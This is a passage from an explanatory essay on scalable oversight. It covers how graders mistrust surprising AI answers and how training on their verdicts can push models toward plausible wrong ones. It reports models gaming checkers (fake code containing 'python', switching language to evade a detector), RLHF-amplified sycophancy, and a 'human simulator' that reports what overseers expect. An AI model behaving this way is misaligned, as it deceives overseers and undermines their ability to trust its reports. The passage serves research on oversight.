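Some surprising results can't be confirmed by a simple calculation. The multiplication method taught in school takes about n² steps to multiply two n-digit numbers, because it multiplies every digit of one by every digit of the other. For million-digit numbers, that is a trillion steps. In 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found a method that takes about n log n steps, or roughly 20 million for numbers of that length, ignoring a constant factor. Mathematicians widely believed that no method could do better, though nobody had proved it. Suppose an AI system then produces an algorithm that needs slightly fewer steps.

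The algorithm would contradict an expectation but no theorem. A computer could check that it multiplies correctly in any number of examples, but examples can't show how the number of steps grows as the numbers get longer, especially when the saving is so slight, so somebody would have to check a proof. An expert who is sure that the bound can't be beaten may stop at the first step that looks odd, and so could reject a correct proof.

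### Machine-checked proof

A *machine-checked proof* does not need that reader to check it. The author writes the statement and every step of the proof in a formal language such as Lean. A small program, the *kernel*, then tests whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier results by a fixed list of rules. It applies the same rules however surprising the conclusion is, so it cannot show the belief bias of the Plymouth students.

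Some of the well-known problems that AI systems have solved now have proofs in this form. Chandra and colleagues give the "dying percolation conjecture" as an example, and cite a guide to its proof in Lean. The conjecture concerns an endless grid of pipes, each open or blocked at random. Water poured in at one point has some chance of spreading forever if the share of open pipes is above a critical value, and no chance if it is below. The conjecture was that the chance is also zero exactly at the critical value. A reader could have dismissed a claimed proof just because the problem had been open for so long, but that history doesn't affect the kernel's check. Alpöge's Jacobian map was also verified in Lean. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Roytburg that this had happened before he woke up the next morning.

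Lean's kernel can also check proofs that are too long for anyone to read. Reading a million lines of Lean at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 35 days, and hardly anyone could follow them at that speed.

People still have to check that the formal statement says what they meant, because a small slip can change its meaning. The unit distance result is that there is a fixed δ above zero such that, for infinitely many n, some arrangement of n points has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs exactly one unit apart. Suppose someone writing this in Lean swaps the order and says that for infinitely many n there is a δ above zero for which some arrangement has that many pairs. Now δ can be different for each n. An ordinary square grid satisfies this version, because it has about 2n such pairs and, for each large n, n^(1 + δ) is smaller than that if δ is small enough. Lean would correctly accept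 a proof of this version, but the proof would not show that Erdős was wrong, since he already knew this weaker fact in 1946.

Readers must also check that the proof doesn't rely on an extra assumption, and Lean can list the assumptions it uses. They also have to trust that the kernel has no bugs. One remedy is to repeat the check in another system. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) does this for Alpöge's map, using Isabelle.

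If a machine-checked theorem sounds false to an expert, the most likely fault is in its statement, which may be a few lines long and which she can read slowly. Her disbelief can help her decide how closely to check the statement, but it is no longer a reason to doubt the steps of the proof, however many there are.

### What people tried and what they accepted

In these mathematical cases, prior belief influenced what people tried more than what they accepted. Gowers never looked for a disproof, Tsimerman backed away from the construction that worked, and van den Essen passed over an expression that would have worked. All three accepted the results once they appeared. Beliefs about what is worth trying also changed quickly. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that after the unit distance result, four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques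 to disprove a version of another old Erdős conjecture.

Expectations can apparently influence an AI system's search too. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, who used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on Erdős's problems, told Quanta that the model made little progress if they said a problem was unsolved. They learned to write prompts that made a problem seem easier than it was.

The pattern depends on answers being easy to check. The Jacobian map fits in a social media post. The unit distance proof came down to a few pages, and Victor Wang, another of the nine who checked it, suspected that people might have been less willing to spend time on the details of a longer argument. OpenAI also had the standing to get nine leading mathematicians to read it. When the people involved can discuss an argument, a mistaken rejection can be corrected quickly. In November 2025, Tao thought he had found a flaw in an argument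 that Wouter van Doorn had worked out without AI and posted online. Van Doorn nearly finished a master's degree in mathematics and works for a customer service company. After a rapid exchange of comments, Tao agreed that the argument worked.

These are also the cases that became famous, and a correct proof that experts wrongly dismissed would not have. Wood adds that the unit distance result doesn't show all the times an AI system has claimed a proof and been wrong. She expects that it will often be easier for such a system to convince people it has a proof than to find a correct one, and she doesn't think mathematicians are ready for that. Mathematicians' caution about the next surprising claim is therefore reasonable, but it is most likely to make them miss a correct result when the argument is long, informal and from someone they have never heard of. Some of the AI-written papers that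 nobody reads may be right. Bloom told Quanta that people now post such papers, 100 to 200 pages long, without the training to verify them, and that no human has read them or will.

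## Do people overseeing AI reject too much or accept too much?

The mathematicians who checked the unit distance proof had the skill to follow it and good reason to be careful. Most people who grade AI answers have less time and know less about the subject, and in experiments they often accept wrong answers. Psychologists call this *automation bias*, the tendency to assume a machine is right and overlook evidence against its answer. If overseers mostly make this mistake, the rejection of correct answers may be a minor problem.

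### Sixteen hours of checking

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to judge answers from a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Each freelancer worked through 48 hard two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. The model was right on 36 of them, but the freelancers knew only that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

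For each question, participants estimated how likely each answer was, read the model's answer and gave a new estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, and gave a final estimate. One group also received six research questions for each answer, which the same model had written to help people check it.

The group with this guidance was right 73 percent of the time and the group without it 74 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Someone who accepted every answer would have scored 75 percent. The research took each person about 16 hours in total, and it raised their confidence in the model's answers even when those answers were wrong.

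Participants' explanations suggest why. Many took it as a good sign when they found nothing against the model's answer. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Finding nothing is good evidence only if the search would probably have found a mistake, and these searches often wouldn't have. For the 12 questions the model got wrong, experts thought only 39 percent of its research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

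These results are consistent with many false rejections, even though they look like simple deference. A participant's score is 36, minus the correct answers they rejected, plus the wrong answers they caught. A score of 74 percent is about 35.5 out of 48, so on average people rejected slightly more correct answers than they caught wrong ones. The average score would be about the same whether they rejected one and caught one, or rejected six and caught five or six.

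The extra questions in the guidance may even have made false rejections more likely. Both groups moved equally far towards the model's answer when it was wrong, but the group with guidance moved less far when it was right.

In an earlier experiment by the same team, 192 people chatted with a model before answering questions. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers, and they were right 73 percent of the time. The other half were right 69 percent of the time and would have done better to defer to the model, which was right 75 percent of the time on its own. Some of the gap may arise because a chatbot can change its answer when a user presses it. In a longer version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report that seeing both arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong.

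### Answer what you know and defer on the rest

In Bowman and colleagues' 2022 experiments on scalable oversight, people working with a chatbot did better than people alone or the chatbot alone. Participants said they had cross-examined the model, which suggests that their questions exposed its mistakes.

Recchia and colleagues re-examined 399 of the attempts, all on questions from a test of factual knowledge. People who answered correctly had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly, and people who sent none were right most often. Hard questions probably take longer to discuss, so this doesn't show that questioning the model did harm. But it fits a simpler strategy, in which people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the others. The pattern didn't appear in a second task, where people had five minutes to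 answer questions about a long story and couldn't have known the answers beforehand.

This strategy works less well as models improve. Suppose a person feels sure of her answer to 30 questions out of 100, and is right about 27 of them. She defers to the model on the other 70. If the model is equally accurate on every question, her results are:

| Model's accuracy | Wrong answers she catches | Correct answers she rejects | Her final score |
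|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 8.1 | 2.1 | 76% |
| 95% | 1.4 | 2.9 | 93.5% |

With the weaker model, trusting her own knowledge raises the overseer's score by six points. With the stronger one, it lowers her score by 1.5 points, because she is usually wrong when she disagrees with it. She also rejects some correct answers, all on subjects she thinks she knows. An observer might miss this and conclude that she only accepts too much, because she defers on most questions with both models.

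### Trust without feedback

People can learn to distrust a bad adviser if someone tells them when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability. Each person then discussed five of the questions with a language model, which argued for the answer the researchers had assigned it. The model was always right, right half the time or always wrong in the first four conversations, and the researchers measured how much people trusted it in the fifth.

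When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the model with a perfect record 67 percent of the time and the always-wrong model 21 percent of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, and the researchers concluded that the two models were equally persuasive. People who grade an AI system's answers to hard questions usually don't find out which of their judgments were wrong either.

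Training in the subject doesn't always stop people from accepting wrong answers either. Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction*, asked 24 undergraduates who had studied digital circuits to compare answers from three AI models. On seven of the ten problems, no model matched the official solution, but 68 percent of the students' judgments marked a wrong answer as correct. This is weak evidence, because the study was small and used another AI model to check the answers against the official ones. It also couldn't have detected false rejections on those seven problems, because there were no correct answers to reject.

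### Advice that people underuse

Research on advice between people found the opposite problem long before chatbots. In these experiments, a person makes an estimate, sees someone else's, and then gives a final one. Researchers measure the *weight of advice*:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose you date a battle to 1850 and your adviser says 1900. If you settle on 1865, you have given the advice a weight of 0.3. Averaging the two estimates would give it a weight of 0.5.

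Ilan Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving other people's advice*, found that people gave their own opinions more weight than the adviser's, and gave advice less weight the further it was from their first estimate. Those who knew more about the subject discounted advice more heavily. Taking the advice still improved people's accuracy, though by less than it could have. In later experiments, Thomas Schultze and colleagues (2015) found that people also gave little weight to advice very close to their own estimate. Such advice mostly made them more confident in that estimate.

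Advice that is far from an overseer's initial estimate may deserve less weight if that estimate was well informed, but advice from a system that knows much more than she does will also be far from it.

Experts make a similar mistake with AI. Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz (2023) gave radiologists an AI system's predictions about X-rays and found that the predictions did not uniformly improve their diagnoses. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own judgment, which the researchers call *automation neglect*. They also treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both came from the same image, which makes agreement seem more reassuring than it is. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid note in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) that a model that assumes both errors described the radiologists' beliefs better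 than 11 alternatives.

Giving every AI prediction too little weight does the most damage to surprising ones. In a simplified version of the model, the radiologist updates her odds like this:

new odds = old odds × (likelihood ratio)^w

A w of 1 means she gives the evidence its full weight. Suppose the AI's prediction has a likelihood ratio of 16, but she uses a w of 0.5 and so treats it as 4. If she had thought a disease 50 percent likely, she ends up at 80 percent when she should be at 94, and would probably make the same diagnosis at both. If she had thought it 10 percent likely, she ends up at 31 percent when she should be at 64. She underweights both predictions equally, but only the surprising one leads her to the wrong verdict.

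A review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), which Recchia and colleagues summarize, also suggests that people override good advice. When an AI system was better than people at a task, people working with it typically did worse than the system alone. On a task with right and wrong answers, that means they rejected correct answers more often than they caught wrong ones.

### When the AI contradicts a first opinion

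Most of these studies average results across advice that confirms a person's view and advice that contradicts it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) separated the two. The study recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge factual claims about the disease. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block bacterial and viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. Each judge answered true or false, took part in three rounds of either debate or consultancy with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and then answered again. In consultancy, the AI consultant argued for a randomly assigned side.

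Debate raised the judges' accuracy on COVID-19 claims from 63 to 70 percent, while accuracy after consultancy was about 60 percent. In the final version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, human judges also assessed claims about climate change, and debate outperformed consultancy by 4 to 10 percentage points across the two topics. On COVID-19, the advantage was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, though the smaller difference could be due to chance.

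The first version of the paper, in which the human judges assessed only COVID-19 claims, reports how often they changed their minds after consultancy. From those results we can work out how often they ended up with the consultant's answer:

| Judges who ended up with the consultant's answer | Consultant agreed with their first answer | Consultant contradicted it |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant was right | 90% | 75% |
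| Consultant was wrong | 81% | 51% |

As in the Plymouth experiments, people accepted fewer answers when they initially disagreed. They rejected 25 percent of correct answers that contradicted their initial view, compared with 10 percent of correct answers that agreed with it. Applying the signal detection formulas to these rates gives thresholds of −0.34 for contradicting answers and −1.07 for agreeing ones. A threshold below zero means a tendency to accept, so contradiction made people stricter, but they still leaned towards accepting. The Plymouth students leaned towards rejecting conclusions they disbelieved, with a threshold of +0.57.

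Discrimination was also higher when the consultant contradicted the judge (0.65 compared with 0.38). This comparison is less reliable because judges who start out wrong may be assessing harder claims than those who start out right.

In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges changed sides about 60 percent of the time when the consultant contradicted them, and half of those who had started with the right answer gave it up. Rahman and colleagues nevertheless write that disagreement frequently triggered resistance. Mainstream judges and sceptics differed more in how they responded to bad advice than to good advice. When a correct consultant contradicted them, 78 percent of mainstream judges and 72 percent of sceptics switched to the right answer. When the consultant was wrong, 61 percent of mainstream judges abandoned a right answer, compared with 39 percent of sceptics.

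Sceptics and mainstream judges were about equally accurate before any AI was involved. Debate moved confidence towards the truth by an average of about 15 points in both groups. Consultancy moved sceptics 7 points towards the truth and mainstream judges 13 points away from it. The labels describe people's general outlook, though, not which claims each person disbelieved.

The judges' initial confidence is more informative. In a debate, one side always argues for the right answer. Judges who began with the wrong answer switched to the right one 62 percent of the time if their confidence was low, 50 percent if it was moderate, and 33 percent if it was strong. So two-thirds of the judges who were confidently wrong rejected the correct answer after hearing a case for it. The researchers tested whether debate differed from consultancy at each level of confidence, but they didn't test whether the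 levels differed from one another, so part of this decline could be chance.

Kovach and colleagues found almost the reverse in a much larger experiment. They showed 377 people photographs of faces and asked how likely it was that each person was over 21. Participants were then given an AI system's judgment of whether the person was more likely over or under 21, and could revise their estimate. Across 60,252 pairs of estimates, people changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted a first estimate close to 0 or 100 percent, and less when they had been unsure.

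People with extreme first estimates moved further than people in the middle. By Bayes' rule, they were too easily moved in comparison, because moderately strong evidence should usually move an estimate of 50 percent much further than one near 0 or 100 percent. But they could still end up rejecting the AI's answer. By a rough straight-line calculation from the reported averages, someone who was certain that a person was under 21 would move to thinking there was a 20 or 25 percent chance that the AI was right, and would still reject its answer if she had to give a verdict.

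*What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of people who use AI to diagnose their own symptoms, describes earlier experiments in which a partner's agreement raised people's confidence more than disagreement lowered it. People considered how strongly a partner agreed with them but not how strongly a partner disagreed. If overseers treat AI systems the same way, an excellent argument against their view may persuade them little more than a mediocre one.

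Outside these experiments, people may encounter few such arguments. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that an AI assistant was more likely to bring up a consideration if it favoured the user's initial leaning. It also reports that users' final opinions stayed closer to that leaning when the assistant sent more validating messages. A user who accepts everything such an assistant says may therefore just be accepting her own initial opinion.

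### Does a firm opinion explain the difference?

People may defer to advice when they have no opinion of their own and reject it when they have a firm one, which would reconcile these findings. The freelancers followed the model, presumably because they had few opinions about Lojban grammar. Radiologists, who have opinions about X-rays, gave the AI too little weight. Yaniv's better-informed participants discounted advice more, and Rahman and colleagues' confident judges were harder to correct.

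Several results don't fit this pattern. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, which used questions that people had answered with high confidence, participants trusted a language model 83 percent of the time and a human adviser 65 percent of the time. The participants may not have been very confident in absolute terms, since other students who tried the questions beforehand averaged 64 percent confidence and 47 percent accuracy. In Rahman and colleagues' study, a consultant talked half of the judges out of a correct answer. Kovach and colleagues' participants changed their estimates most when they had started out nearly certain, whether or not they said they were confident in their first estimate.

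The way people receive advice seems to matter too. Jones and colleagues found that a conversation with a language model was much more persuasive than a one-line statement of its answer. In conversation, a model can respond to objections and flatter the person, and flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. The radiologists received only a prediction, which may be partly why they gave it little weight. But Kovach and colleagues' participants saw only a single line of advice, and it still influenced them most when it contradicted them, so the format doesn't explain everything either.

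The kind of belief may matter as well as its strength. A person can be nearly certain about the age of a face in a photograph yet have no reason to defend that opinion. The contractor's belief that closing a road slows traffic comes from years of driving, and giving it up would mean doubting much else she believes about roads. None of these experiments compares the two kinds of belief at the same level of confidence.

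A firm opinion can help an overseer as well as mislead her. Jones and colleagues found that people who had been confident in their first answer were persuaded more often by true arguments than by false ones, while people who had been unsure were persuaded about equally often by both. Confident people may know enough to spot a bad argument, or may try harder to find a fault in it. If so, choosing overseers with no opinions would reduce false rejections but let through more wrong answers.

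Almost none of this research measures how often people reject correct answers because they find them surprising, and most of the studies report only overall accuracy. Rahman and colleagues' consultancy experiment comes closest. It included 83 sessions in which a correct consultant contradicted the judge, but the 25 percent rejection rate doesn't separate judges who leaned slightly the other way from those who found the answer absurd. The claims also weren't very surprising. A judge who had thought cloth masks worked as well as surgical ones could accept that they don't without much difficulty. To find out what happens with a conclusion like the road closure, researchers would have to record how unlikely each person thought it was, show them a correct argument for it, and count how many still rejected it.

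## What does a system learn from a grader who distrusts surprising answers?

If a grader accepts plausible wrong answers somewhat more often than surprising correct ones, a system trained on those verdicts can end up giving the wrong answer nearly every time. (A grader here is whoever or whatever supplies the marks that become the reward. It may be an overseer, an AI model acting as judge, or a program that compares answers with a key.)

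### How training magnifies a preference

A model that pursues reward without limit tends to drift into odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore usually train it to maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. The best possible solution to this problem has a simple form:

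new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The old probability is how often the starting model gives the answer. The reward, in this example, is the probability that the grader accepts it. Exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so to get probabilities that add up to 1, one divides the right-hand side for each answer by the sum over all possible answers. A smaller β weakens the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so differences in reward have more effect.

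With only two possible answers, one correct and one wrong, the result takes a few lines to derive. Let p₀ be the share of correct answers before training and p the share afterwards, and let the rewards be r_C and r_W. Training looks for the p that maximises

p × r_C + (1 − p) × r_W − β × [p × ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))]

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero and rearranging gives

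new odds of a correct answer = old odds × exp((r_C − r_W) / β)

This looks like Bayes' rule, with the exponential in place of the likelihood ratio. Real training only approximates the formula. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia say in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) that common methods come close if training runs nearly to the end and the model is flexible enough.

On questions like the one about the link road, the correct answer is surprising and a wrong one is plausible. Suppose the model starts out 60 percent correct on them, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and the grader accepts the correct answer 56 percent of the time and the plausible wrong one 71 percent of the time. The acceptance rates are the pooled Plymouth rates for syllogisms, used here as an illustration because they don't measure how people grade AI systems. At β = 0.1 the exponent is −0.15/0.1 = −1.5, which multiplies the odds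 by 0.22 and leaves the model about 25 percent correct. At β = 0.05 it ends up 7 percent correct.

| Grader | Accepts the correct answer | Accepts the wrong answer | Correct after training, β = 0.1 | Correct after training, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrusts surprising answers | 56% | 71% | 25% | 7% |
| Makes errors regardless of plausibility | 73% | 41% | 97% | 99.9% |

The rates for the grader in the bottom row are the Plymouth figures averaged over believable and unbelievable conclusions, so on an even mix of the two this grader makes as many mistakes as the other. But its error rates don't depend on whether a conclusion is believable, and the correct answer keeps a lead of 32 points.

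Training shifts the system toward whichever answer has the higher reward, and β and the scale of the reward determine the exact percentages. If the wrong answer has the higher reward, more training makes the system more likely to give it.

A model that is already sure of the right answer loses less accuracy at first. Shapira and colleagues show that the shift shrinks towards zero as the starting model approaches certainty. With the biased grader, a model that starts 99 percent correct falls only to 96 percent at β = 0.1, but to 83 percent at β = 0.05.

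### Random and systematic errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls a grading error *random* if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and *systematic* if it depends on some other feature of the question or answer, such as its format or, in our case, how plausible the answer sounds.

A grader can make many random errors and still accept correct answers more often than wrong ones. If each verdict has a 40 percent chance of being wrong, the grader accepts 60 percent of correct answers and 40 percent of wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, describes an experiment that reversed the rewards on 40 percent of the questions. The model's score on a mathematics test still rose from about 5 to 72 percent, compared with 76 percent when all the rewards were right. But a Llama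 model in the same experiment collapsed when the rewards on 30 percent of the questions were reversed.

The survey also describes a theoretical analysis based on J, the share of correct answers a grader accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. The analysis predicts that a model improves when J is positive, learns nothing when it is zero and gets worse when it is negative. A developer who tested the biased grader on an even mix of questions would measure a J of 0.32 and see no reason to worry, even though J is −0.15 on the questions with surprising answers.

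### How the average can rise

When the correct answer is plausible and the wrong one is surprising, the same grader, at the Plymouth rates, accepts 89 percent of correct answers and 10 percent of wrong ones. Training at β = 0.1 then raises the model's accuracy from 60 percent to nearly 100. If one question in five has a surprising correct answer, the model's overall accuracy rises from 60 to 85 percent, but its accuracy on those questions falls from 60 to 25 percent.

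The grader's records look fine too. On the surprising questions, approval rises from 62 to 67 percent during training because the model gives more of the answers the grader likes. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study models trained with automatic checkers and work out the conditions under which reward rises while correctness falls. They prove that what a developer observes during such training is in general not enough to detect the wrong answers a checker accepts. Their remedy uses audits to provide extra feedback about which answers are correct.

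Gupta and Joshi report a real case of losses hidden in an average. When researchers rewarded three models for agreeing with the majority of their own attempts, the models lost the ability to solve 21.6 percent of the problems and gained only 0.7 percent, while their average score stayed flat or rose. Breaking the score down by problem exposed the loss, though no overseer's disbelief was involved. To detect similar losses on surprising answers, a developer needs questions whose answers somebody knows for certain, and a record of which answers people found hard to believe.

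### From one verdict to answers nobody read

A reward model trained on the contractor's marks predicts how she would mark answers she never saw, based on what they have in common with the ones she did. If she once rejected a good answer because she misread a number, the model has little to generalise from. But if she rejected both the road closure and a proposal to speed up buses by cutting stops, the model may learn to give low scores to any plan that improves a service by removing part of it.

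Collecting more verdicts averages out random mistakes but not systematic ones. More data from the unbiased grader gives a better estimate of the correct answer's 32-point lead, while more data from the biased grader gives a better estimate of that answer's 15-point deficit. Shapira and colleagues prove a version of this for preferences between pairs of answers. If data is unlimited and the reward formula can reproduce the raters' preferences exactly, a bias in those preferences becomes a gap of the same sign in the rewards.

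Using an AI model as the grader may not help. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that AI judges can grade by their own beliefs even when they have an answer key. The study replaced the reference answers with other answers, and the judges often failed to follow the new key. These failures almost disappeared when the replacement matched what a judge already believed.

### Three things the system might learn

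The formula predicts which answers a model will give but not what it will believe, if "believe" is the right word. The model may adopt the conventional view. It would then use the wrong answer in later reasoning, and a traffic model trained this way would plan the city's next bridge assuming that extra roads always help.

Alternatively, the model may still represent the right answer internally but give the one the overseer expects. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the classic account of how this could happen. In its thought experiment, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, using plans too complicated for people to follow. The system can predict what the camera will show, so in some sense it "knows" whether the diamond is still there or a thief has tampered with the camera. The developers train an extra component, the *reporter*, to answer questions about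 this, using cases where people are confident of the answer.

The reporter could learn either of two procedures. A *direct translator* looks up what the system has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from watching the video and gives that as its answer. If people label every training case correctly, both procedures fit the data equally well. If people mislabel even one, the human simulator fits better because it reproduces the mistake.

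Christiano and colleagues mostly considered the case in which people make no labelling mistakes, but graders who reject true answers make many. Suppose half of a model's questions have a plausible true answer and half have a surprising one, again at the Plymouth rates. A system that always gives the true answer is approved 89 percent of the time on the first half and 56 percent on the second, or about 73 percent overall. A system that always gives the answer the grader expects is approved 89 percent of the time on the first half and 71 percent on the second, or 80 percent overall.

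A third, much better possibility is that the system learns to argue for surprising truths more clearly. The worked example assumed that every correct answer was equally convincing, but a model can explain the same conclusion well or badly. Suppose one correct answer in ten comes with an explanation so clear that the grader accepts it 80 percent of the time. At β = 0.1, the correct share still falls from 60 to 40 percent. At β = 0.05 it falls only to 49 percent, and at β = 0.02 it rises to 93 percent, with nearly all the correct answers clearly explained. Strong training favours whichever response has the highest acceptance rate, even if that response was rare at first.

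Unfortunately, the same is true of well-argued falsehoods. If one wrong answer in ten came with an argument that the grader accepted 90 percent of the time, the share of correct answers at β = 0.02 would be about 1 percent. So this hope depends on it being easier to convince the particular grader of surprising truths than of plausible falsehoods.

### Do human preferences favour the expected answer?

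An experiment can directly show that training selects for plausibility over correctness only if a grader marks down correct answers because they seem unlikely and the model then gives fewer of them. Most of the evidence shows only one of these two things.

People who rate AI answers do prefer familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that had equal ratings for correctness. They modelled the reward as

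reward = true quality + α × log(probability of the text under a base model)

A base model is trained only to predict text, so the probability it assigns to a text measures how typical the wording is. If raters didn't care about typicality, α would be zero. The estimate was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both much larger than chance would explain.

Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum raises the old probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. If two answers are equally good and the base model gives one of them twice as often, then with α equal to β it will give that one four times as often after training. Zhang and colleagues use this to explain why trained models tend to repeat the same few jokes and stories. (Models can err in the other direction. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some are more varied than the text they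 are supposed to match, depending on the model and the data.)

This suggests, but doesn't show, that raters prefer plausibility to correctness. The pairs were matched on correctness, so no rater had to choose between a correct answer and a typical one. Correctness was itself a rating, so a true answer that the raters disbelieved would count as incorrect. A surprising conclusion can also have typical wording. For example, one can state Braess's paradox in ordinary prose.

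Shapira and colleagues studied a closer case, comparing true answers with false ones. They took factual questions and added an incorrect hint from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward.

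They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward, which has much the same effect as training. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answer endorsed the user's mistake more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less often on the rest.

Here, selection on a learned reward does promote false answers over true ones. But the false belief is the user's, stated in the prompt, and the raters whose judgments trained those reward models may have been rewarding politeness. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that part of the bias comes from raters who share the misconception and favour the answer that matches their own view. If so, the bias should be worse when the person who writes the question also grades the answers. They didn't test this.

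### Learning from a weaker supervisor

A system can avoid copying some of its grader's mistakes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues (2023) trained models from the GPT-4 family on labels written by much smaller models, to simulate people supervising a system more capable than themselves. The strong models almost always did better than their weak supervisors. On standard language tasks, the largest ones often closed more than half of the gap between the supervisor and a strong model trained on correct labels. When predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, as a reward model does, they usually closed only about a tenth of the gap.

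The students copied some of their supervisors' errors, agreeing with them more often than the supervisors were right. When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it fitted the bad labels more closely. Larger students copied fewer errors. Adding a term to the training objective that rewards a student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the label, raised the typical share of the performance gap closed from about 25 to nearly 80 percent on language tasks with the widest size gap.

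These models are old now, and later work has mostly tried to explain the result. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, explore whether complementary knowledge explains it. If the student and supervisor know different things, a student that starts out less accurate can still overtake its supervisor. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that in a simple model a student can learn the easy features of a task from its teacher and get the hard ones from its earlier training.

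How reassuring this is depends on what kind of mistakes people make. Burns and colleagues thought errors would be most dangerous if they were systematic and easy to learn, and they cite the human simulator as the worrying case. A small model's mistakes may be hard to imitate because they follow no pattern a larger model would recognise. But people who reject answers for sounding absurd make mistakes that follow a pattern, and a model trained on much of what people have written could probably learn it very easily. None of the experiments sorted the supervisors' errors by plausibility, so they show that models copy errors but only suggest which errors a model would copy here.

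### Checkers that reject correct answers

False rejections are common in training, though mostly for mundane reasons. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 answers to mathematics problems that a rule-based checker had marked wrong and found that 38.5 percent were correct. The checker had rejected them because of wording, formatting and notation, much as in the physics audit.

By wrongly rejecting correct attempts, the checker mainly reduced the number of problems the model could learn from. The training method compares several attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt gets the same mark. Early in training, the checker found no correct attempt on half of the problems, when the true figure was 35 percent. Having a small language model review the rejections sped up training and improved the final scores. The checker's errors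 didn't reward false answers, so this isn't evidence that training selected for plausibility.

Egashira and colleagues provide the best evidence that false rejections may do little lasting harm. They trained small models on arithmetic and deliberately broke the checker in several ways. When the checker rejected every correct answer in a common format, the models dropped the format and eventually did about as well as with a perfect checker. They recovered even when it rejected every correct answer written in English. One model switched to Chinese, and the other got past the language detector by repeating English words.

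In both cases a model could avoid the rejection and still be right. When a grader rejects an answer because the answer itself is surprising, the model can only argue for it better or change it. Egashira and colleagues add that if a checker rejects everything from some field, training in that field will at best stall.

False acceptances did far more damage in the same experiments. When the checker also accepted numbers close to the right one, nearly every attempt earned full marks after about 50 steps, and the models stopped improving well short of what they could have reached. When it accepted anything containing the word "python", one model learned to write fake code with arbitrary results, and its accuracy fell to almost zero. An overseer who distrusts surprising answers makes both kinds of error on the same question. She rejects the correct answer and accepts a plausible wrong one, which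 the model can switch to.

There is some evidence that graders wrongly reject correct answers more often when the problems are too hard for them. In a study that Gupta and Joshi summarise, AI judges working without an answer key rejected 49 percent of correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, but only 0.6 percent of those to the easiest quarter. Those judges weren't training anything, but surprising answers are more likely on hard problems, so the result suggests that a training signal would go wrong there.

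### The judge that doubted former countries

The most direct evidence so far comes from a study of state capitals. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two small models, from the Llama and Qwen families, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 point if a judge accepted it and nothing if the judge rejected it, while "I don't know" earned half a point. A correct answer that the judge accepted less than half the time therefore earned less on average than "I don't know".

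One of the judges was an AI model that Yue and Vance had made strict to teach the models to admit uncertainty. It accepted only answers it rated more than 98 percent likely to be right. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it rated that answer 96 percent likely. Among the 750 training questions, Llama correctly answered 12 about former states, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers.

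Before training, Llama could name the capitals of 187 former states that were not in the training questions. Afterwards it refused to name 98 percent of them, including those of the Roman Empire, Yugoslavia and Austria-Hungary. It still named nearly all the capitals of present-day countries.

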